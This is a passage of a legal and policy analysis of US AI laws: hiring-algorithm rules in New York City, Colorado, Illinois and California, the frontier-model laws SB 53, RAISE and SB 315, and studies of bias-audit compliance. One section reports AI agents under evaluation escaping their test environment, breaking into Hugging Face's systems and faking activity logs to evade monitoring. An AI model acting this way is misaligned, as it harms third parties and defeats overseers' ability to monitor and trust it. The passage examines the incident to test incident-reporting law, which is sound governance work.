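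Frida Polli, the founder of the assessment company Pymetrics, also objected to the technical test. In a statement that a colleague read at the hearing, she argued that the council had meant to treat old and new hiring technologies equally. A computer-scored aptitude test from the 1990s can disadvantage a group as badly as a language model can, but it may fall outside the rule if people chose its questions and weights. Pymetrics had a commercial interest in seeing its older competitors audited, but her point still holds because an applicant rejected by either kind of software loses the same job.

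The most serious weakness of the three tests is that outsiders can't check them. Few recruiters write down percentages as the hospital and the publisher do, so the "weight" of a score is often whatever the employer later reports. In January 2023, BSA asked whether a company had to keep evidence that its tool was out of scope, for instance because recruiters could disregard the score. The draft didn't mention such a duty, and BSA took this to mean there was none. The final definition didn't add one either. This is one reason an employer that publishes nothing may be either breaking the law or outside its scope, the condition that *Null Compliance* is named after. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed covering any output that is "an important or significant factor" in a decision. The publisher would find that wording harder to avoid, but someone would still have to judge what is significant.

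### The same employers in other states

The table moves the three employers to Colorado, Illinois and California and assumes that each is large enough for the law in question.

| Law or rule | Use that triggers it | Employers covered | Maker of the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed before it took effect) | AI output assists a decision and could change it | All three | Unclear; strongest case for duties if hiring was an intended use |
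| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Output "materially influences" the decision | Insurer and hospital; publisher probably | Bound if it sells a decision tool; unclear if it only supplies the model |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI use in hiring and other employment decisions | All three | Not bound |
| California civil-rights rules | Software makes a decision or helps a person make it | All three | Unclear; liable only if it acts as the employer's agent |
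| California privacy rules (automated decisions, from January 2027) | Software decides without real human involvement | Insurer | No duties towards applicants; a duty to assess training risks is possible |

Colorado's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" systems, which it defined as those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. An output was a substantial factor if an AI system generated it, it assisted the decision, and it could alter the outcome. The chatbot's ranking of Ben ahead of Ana at the publisher met all three conditions. It would still have been a substantial factor at a weight of 30 percent, or at 10 percent if the marks were close.

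The 2024 act also excluded software including spreadsheets, calculators and tools that converse with consumers in natural language to inform them or answer questions. A conversational tool qualified only if it had a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content. General-purpose chatbots largely fit this description, but a chatbot lost the exclusion once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. For example, a chatbot that answered questions about a company's holiday policy would have been exempt until the company used it to rank job applicants.

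It was less clear whether that second use would have bound the chatbot's maker. The act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care over the risks of a system's "intended and contracted uses". A company that advertised its chatbot to recruiters would have had trouble avoiding this duty. If its contract prohibited use in employment decisions and the publisher ignored this, the company would have had a good defence. The uncertainty mattered because the duties were substantial. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* lists documentation on training data and discrimination risks, a public inventory of uses, and a duty to tell the attorney general and deployers about a discrimination risk within 90 days of discovering it.

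The replacement act removed much of this. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it no longer requires impact assessments. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the maker of a tool no longer has a special duty of care that might have forced it to change the product. The maker's remaining duties are mostly to inform deployers and to keep records for three years. These duties resemble the first two steps of the four-step scale.

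Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger consumer protection and people worried about costs, with many in the technology industry warning that companies would avoid Colorado. The act never took effect, so nobody can say whether they would have done so.

The new act covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences consequential decisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes this technology as tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations. A ranking of CVs fits that description. The word "materially" suggests a stricter test than the old one, under which a factor only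 had to be capable of altering the outcome, but the publisher's ranking would probably meet it because it changed who got an interview. The act does not cover a chatbot that only talks with applicants about parking, because it influences no such decision. The 2024 exclusion would have left it out too.

The important question for model makers in Colorado is now who made the decision tool. A developer that sells a CV-ranking product is in the same position as the Ohio vendor, but one that supplies only a general-purpose model can argue that its customer made the tool by writing the instructions and connecting the result to a hiring process. That argument is stronger when a vendor stands between the developer and the hospital than when the hospital uses the developer's chatbot directly.

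Illinois's HB 3773 applies regardless of how much weight an employer gives to AI output. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so chatbots plainly qualify. The insurer, the hospital and the publisher are all covered, and would still be covered if they reduced the ranking's share to 5 percent. It is less clear whether employers must notify applicants, because the statute requires notice to "employees" but the uses it lists include screening people who are not yet employees. The AI provisions apply to employers and impose no duties on the model's developer.

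California has two separate sets of rules. One comes from the state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's employment discrimination law. These rules define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates" a human's decision about one. They have been in force since October 2025 and exclude word processors and spreadsheets. They cover all three employers, because even the publisher's ranking facilitates a decision.

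Those rules also count a company as an employer's agent if it performs a function such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf. A vendor that rejects candidates for its customers could well be an agent. The model's developer is less clearly one, since it processes text on request and may not know that the text is a CV. But the definition includes people who act "indirectly" for an employer, so a court would have to decide how far down the supply chain it extends.

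The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules define a covered decision much more narrowly. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means reaching a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The insurer has no such person. The hospital's recruiter probably qualifies, so the same hiring process would fall under New York City's law but not California's privacy rules.

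The privacy rules contain the provision that comes closest to covering model developers. A business must assess the privacy risks of using personal information to train a technology that it intends for significant decisions about people, including hiring. "Intends" includes permitting others to use the technology in that way. A developer that trains on its users' conversations and lets customers screen applicants with the resulting model may therefore have to do this assessment, even if it never sees a CV. It could try to avoid the duty by prohibiting that use in its terms of service, which would cost far less than retraining the model.

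## Whom the frontier-model laws cover

Whether California's SB 53 applies depends on the computing power used to train a model and the annual revenue of the group that made it. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, so a company that California's law doesn't cover will almost always be exempt from the other two.

### Four nested definitions

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, in which each of four definitions builds on the one before:

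- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This is in effect a general-purpose model.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
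- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (adjustable numbers) by the tokens (words or word fragments) in its training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the threshold. With half as much text, it would be well below the threshold.

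| Duty or sanction under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report at each release: contact route, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in that report | No | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
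| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework, reviewed every year | No | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for the state | No | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident violates the act but owes no civil penalty under it, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

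### Which companies qualify

California does not publish a list of the companies its law covers. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose voluntary safety commitments the bill would turn into law. All four almost certainly count as large frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI probably do too, but that depends on how much computing power they put into their own models, which companies seldom disclose.

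The laws can also cover foreign companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as binding any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. A reasonable guess is that the laws cover five to ten companies, perhaps including one or two from China.

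Official lists should appear after January 2027, when New York and Illinois begin requiring large developers to file disclosure statements and must publish the names of those that have filed. A company's absence from a list could mean that it failed to file or that it never crossed the threshold. This is the null compliance problem again, though there will be far fewer companies to check.

### How fine-tuning and affiliates count

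The count of operations includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not be covered. Suppose a start-up downloads a frontier model with public weights and uses 10^23 operations to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The altered model is arguably still a frontier model, since the original training run counts. But the start-up has used only a thousandth of the threshold, so it has no duties under SB 53. The original developer must report incidents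 involving "its" frontier models, but the act does not settle whether an altered copy is still one of them.

The revenue test counts the revenue of the developer and all its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore large if its parent company has $3 billion in sales, even if the parent's business has nothing to do with AI. xAI would presumably have to add the revenue of any other company that Elon Musk controls. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

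Because money from investors is not revenue, a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing is not a large frontier developer, even if it has trained one of the most capable models in the world. If it uses that model only internally, it has no release to report on and does not have to publish a framework or send risk summaries to the state. This is a serious gap, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) justified the internal-use summaries in its September 2025 bill analysis by arguing that the gravest risks may emerge well before a release.

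### What the thresholds miss

The same analysis gives DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, as an example of a modern frontier model. DeepSeek reports that the model underlying R1 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the engineers' formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of SB 53's threshold. R1 would probably also fall below the default threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

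SB 53 does not cover specialised models of any size, because it applies only to foundation models, which must be designed for generality. It would therefore not apply to the maker of the system in the committee's example of chemical-weapons risk, a drug-design model that researchers changed in 2022 to favour toxicity. Within six hours, the changed model had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents.

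The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A company can work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold, and small firms do not have to prove that their models are harmless. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

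### What changed before the bill passed

The bill was considerably broader in July 2025, as an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows. The table compares that version, including changes the committee was then proposing, with the final act.

| Provision | July 2025 | Enacted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million, proposed by the committee | $500 million for the heavier duties |
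| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable with or without harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only for death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to evade monitoring | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
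| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030, proposed by the committee | None |

The bill left the maximum penalty blank in early July and later set it at $10 million, which the September amendments cut to $1 million. Those amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and added the ban on local rules. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic also gave technical assistance.

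Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 broadened the law, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The July draft treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as dangerous. The final act counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker is outside that part of the definition.

The change to internal-use assessments keeps their summaries secret, so outsiders lose some of the best evidence of whether developers have changed how they handle unreleased models. The legislature reasoned that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies lawmakers receive may have passages redacted as trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the state will produce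 a yearly report on incidents that doesn't name companies.

### Testing the incident definition on a real event

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53, which had then been in force for about six months, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

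Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the event does not meet this test, regardless of what the agents had access to.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but this requires mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Nothing reported about the intrusion comes close to either.

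Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but again no one was injured. Under the July draft, property damage or financial loss would have been enough, and Hugging Face's costs of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage might have qualified.

Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no actual harm, but whether this category applies is much less clear. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

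The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation of their hacking ability. KQED wrote that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. On a literal reading, the exception does not apply because that evaluation was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the damage was minor and that a billion-dollar loss was never likely. But the act lists three routes to catastrophe, and two of them are a cyberattack without human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. Fortune (2026) reported that less than a month later, OpenAI said an upcoming model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. This makes the larger risk harder to dismiss, although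 it concerns a different model.

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, its official Jonathan Snow told an Assembly hearing on 10 August. A spokesperson added that the act is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. LawAI, a legal research group, examined whether the breach was reportable under the three states' laws, which define the term identically, and found the answer "far from clear". The wording supports LawAI's caution more than the state's confidence, and a careful company would probably have filed a report.

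The July draft did not require an event to increase catastrophic risk, so the faked logs would very likely have made this one reportable. The amendment therefore probably determined whether OpenAI had to report the event, in the first serious test of the law. A report would have been confidential, however, and the public learned of the event because OpenAI chose to disclose it. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

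### Wiener's broader bill and the governor's objections

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, and that critics who had called the risks it addressed science fiction were wrong. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties would have covered property damage and imminent risks to public safety as well as injuries. For a first offence, they could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum.

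Wiener is probably right that the bill would have applied, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the intrusion, since a company can pass an audit and still misjudge how well it has contained a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, argued more narrowly that California would by now have required companies to undergo audits and guard against loss of control.

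In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 adopted some of the report's recommendations.

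The same objection about size applies to SB 53, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom did gain a lighter burden on companies. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the act as a way to protect the public while the industry kept growing. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom also offered the act as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

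After the intrusion, Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, so the legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI might support such a change. It asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

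### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on condition that lawmakers amend it. The table compares the other two laws with the amended text, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

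| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Four categories | Same | Same |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that one occurred | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Framework | Describes how the company approaches ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same topics | As California |
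| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Use of an equivalent federal rule instead | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

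The 72-hour deadline gives officials earlier warning but doesn't make more events reportable. If California's reading of the Hugging Face intrusion is correct, New York's law would not have required a report either. Because the other two states have higher penalties for repeat violations, four violations would cost a company at most $10 million in each of them, compared with $4 million in California.

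New York also dropped a remedy. According to PYMNTS, the original act let the attorney general seek fines and a court order, which could have required a developer to change its conduct. The penalty section of the amended act mentions only fines.

Illinois's main addition to California's model is its audit requirement. Under SB 315, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can insist on on-site review and limit note-taking. That access matters because a developer can otherwise restrict what outsiders examine. Mission Local reports that in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, and could look at only 18 days of activity. Under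 the Illinois act, a developer cannot put its internal controls or compliance with its framework off limits to the auditor. However, the audits are annual, and the act does not require a separate one after an incident.

### A patchwork or one standard

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's act as part of "an emerging patchwork", while DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for transparency. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

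The texts of the laws support DLA Piper's view. A developer can meet most of the demands of all three laws by writing one framework with the detail New York requires, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor for Illinois. No state forbids what another requires, so "patchwork" describes these laws much less accurately than it describes the hiring laws.

The agencies that apply the laws could still interpret them differently. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and several colleagues, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere. But New York's new office does not have to follow California's interpretation. From January 2027 it could decide that faked activity logs do demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would then have to report an event like the Hugging Face intrusion to New York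 within 72 hours, but would still not have to report it to California.

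## What New York employers published

Deterrence theory predicted that few employers would publish bias audits under Local Law 144 while enforcement was weak, and that most published results would be favourable. Two research teams have since collected the published audits, and researchers in a companion study interviewed auditors. The teams found few audits, and most of the ratios in them were above 0.8. It is much harder to work out how many employers broke the law, or whether the law led anyone to change their software.

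### The search of 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance*, a team led from Cornell University had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students, who earned extra credit in a lecture course, received an hour of training and acted as job seekers. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

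The students recorded anything that looked relevant, and the researchers then checked it. Only 31 percent of the documents that students recorded as possible audits were audits. Large companies' websites also carried privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which even trained searchers mistook for the documents they wanted.

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
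|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit and 3 percent had posted a notice. Only 11 had posted both. Another seven had posted an audit but no notice. Some of these may have had no New York vacancy to post a notice for, or may have sent the notice by email or post, which the law allows.

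These percentages describe firms that hire graduates into professional jobs, and may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The team built its sample from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and the employers whose audits it had found in a pilot search that summer. It dropped companies based far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of them at random.

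Including the pilot employers probably raised the count. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers, and a random draw of 391 from 511 would include about 11 of them. If so, more than half of the 18 audits came from employers the team already knew had posted one, and the rate among the rest was closer to 2 percent than 5 percent.

Ordinary applicants would probably find even less than the students did. Students who found nothing had often clicked through 17 to 19 pages before giving up. Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

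### Seven explanations for a missing audit

The search found no audit from 373 employers. This does not prove that any of them violated the law, a problem the study calls "null compliance." The study lists seven possible explanations for finding no audit, and they have different legal consequences.

| Explanation for finding nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated employment decision tool (AEDT) | No |
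| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if it has no published audit |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that judgement is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps it private to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if it still uses the tool |
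| It has an audit and sends its notice by email or post | Not by sending the notice that way, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where hardly anyone will find them | Possibly, since the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, gives the example in *New Research* of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but says it gives equal weight to a couple of other factors. Nobody outside the company is likely to find out if its hiring managers rely mainly on the AI's assessment.

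Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 14 audits would amount to 70 percent compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 267 employers with New York openings, but 7 percent if it covered 200 of them.

Reports of the study often skipped this step. In *New York City AI Law Is a Bust*, Maurer (2024) told a human-resources audience that employers appeared to be "largely ignoring" the law. The count of 18 in 391 does not establish this, though it may be true. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of hiring data from a public employment agency in Barcelona, goes further and calls all 391 "covered employers", although the researchers chose them without knowing which used a covered tool.

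### What the employers replied

After the search, the team emailed the employers to ask whether it had missed anything. It sent 387 messages in the second round and received 26 completed surveys, a response rate of about 7 percent. Another 15 employers got in touch some other way.

Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. They may have used no hiring software, or they may have weighted its score just low enough to fall outside the law, like the publisher that gave a chatbot's ranking a weight of 30 percent. The survey could not distinguish these cases, and an employer that was breaking the law had a strong reason not to reply.

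Two of the remaining three employers supplied audits that the students had not found. The third said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. This is the study's clearest example of an employer changing its practices, and it fits the prediction that employers would confine any change to New York jobs. The vendor's product was used a little less there, but the vendor did not need to alter it.

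Other employers posted documents that contradicted themselves. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool was not an AEDT. Several websites had statements that students first mistook for the required notice. Some of these said the company did not use AEDTs, and others said it did not rely on them alone, which does not exempt it from the law.

### A larger collection of audits

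In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and did not limit themselves to a sample of employers. They spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors. This appears to be the latest full count. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises a later audit by the State Comptroller, which examined the city's enforcement.

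The collection included audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. Gerchick and colleagues contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. The gap overstates the case against employers, because this software may do little more than store CVs and schedule interviews. Even a company that uses it to score people may not hire in New York, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply.

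Many of the published documents were also incomplete. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86 percent of the audits. For 62 percent, they could not tell which job the tool screened people for. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless somebody had saved them. A public city archive would have prevented this, but the law did not create one.

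### What an impact ratio measures

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which is exactly the four-fifths rule's threshold. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78. An employer can still defend a result below the threshold, for instance by showing that the test measures something the job requires.

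When a tool scores candidates and leaves the employer to decide who goes forward, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. They work for Holistic AI, which conducts these audits.

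Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25. The published audit would be accurate, but a woman could learn almost nothing from it about her chance of an interview.

### Mostly favourable ratios

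The 18 reports in *Null Compliance* included duplicates, because some employers had posted the same document as their vendor. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine (2.3 percent) were below 0.8. Elsewhere, the study gives the share at or above 0.8 as 96 percent, and later papers repeat that figure, but the study's own count gives nearly 98 percent.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. An audit that reports every category can have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for their combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 percent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows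 that both findings could be true of similar tools.

All of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing applicants by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-white applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. The other 59 percent showed no such clear pattern.

According to deterrence theory, the published ratios are high because employers withhold the low ones. *Null Compliance* provides some direct support by describing one employer that took its audit down before the search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

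The interviews with auditors are better evidence. According to *Null Compliance*, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most of the hiring tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. Auditors have a commercial interest in describing tools as risky, and the study gives no count of clients who withheld an audit. Still, these accounts suggest that some employers decide whether to publish an audit based on its results.

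Still, half of the audits in the larger collection included a bad number, so employers did not hide all of them. An employer may worry less about a low ratio for a small combined group than about one for all women or all Black applicants. Some may also have published because their lawyers thought visibly breaking the city's law was riskier than publishing a bad number. The theory is broadly right, but legal fear evidently did not lead every employer to the same decision.

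### How missing data can hide a low ratio

An auditor can calculate selection rates by race or sex only for applicants who report them. Many don't, and Local Law 144 requires auditors to exclude those applicants from the calculation. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that the audit must at least state how many people it excluded. In the larger collection, 83 percent of audits reported missing race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without.

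Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower figure assumes the tool rejected all of them, and the upper figure assumes it selected all of them. Dividing each figure by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

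Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. Another 30 applicants do not state their sex. The table keeps the men's rate at 50 percent throughout, as the researchers' method does.

| Assumption about the 30 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 / 100 = 45.0% | 0.90 |
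| Half are women, and the tool rejected those women | 45 / 115 = 39.1% | 0.78 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them all | 45 / 130 = 34.6% | 0.69 |
| All are women, and the tool selected them all | 75 / 130 = 57.7% | 1.15 |

The published ratio is well above 0.8, but it would fall below that threshold if only half of the missing applicants were women the tool rejected. The ratio in the last row is above 1 because women would in that case be selected at a higher rate than men. Under the law's definition, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.87 for men instead.

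Under the widest assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Both figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools discriminate, since a tool is unlikely to reject every applicant who skips a question. But they show that a good published ratio often proves little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated the people who withheld their data, which may help auditors narrow the range.

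Missing data affects small groups most. When a group has few known applicants, even a small number of unknown ones can change its ratio drastically. The city's rules also let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the reports the Cornell team analysed, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exclusion avoids unreliable ratios from tiny samples, but applicants from these groups may find no figure for their own group.

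### Audits that did not test the employer's own use

About three-quarters of the reports in the larger collection used historical data, meaning results from real applicants. The city lets employers that use the same tool pool such data, even for different jobs, which gives the auditor more applicants to work with. But if one bank interviews the top tenth of candidates and another interviews the top half, the combined figures may not describe either bank accurately. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit.

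They also found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to share some underlying results. The audits may have used pooled data, which could be lawful, but they did not mention pooling. A job seeker comparing two employers could therefore mistake the same results for separate findings.

Another 16 percent of reports used test data, which the rules permit when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit. Some of this data had little to do with the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, so the audit would have looked favourable however the real software treated people. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

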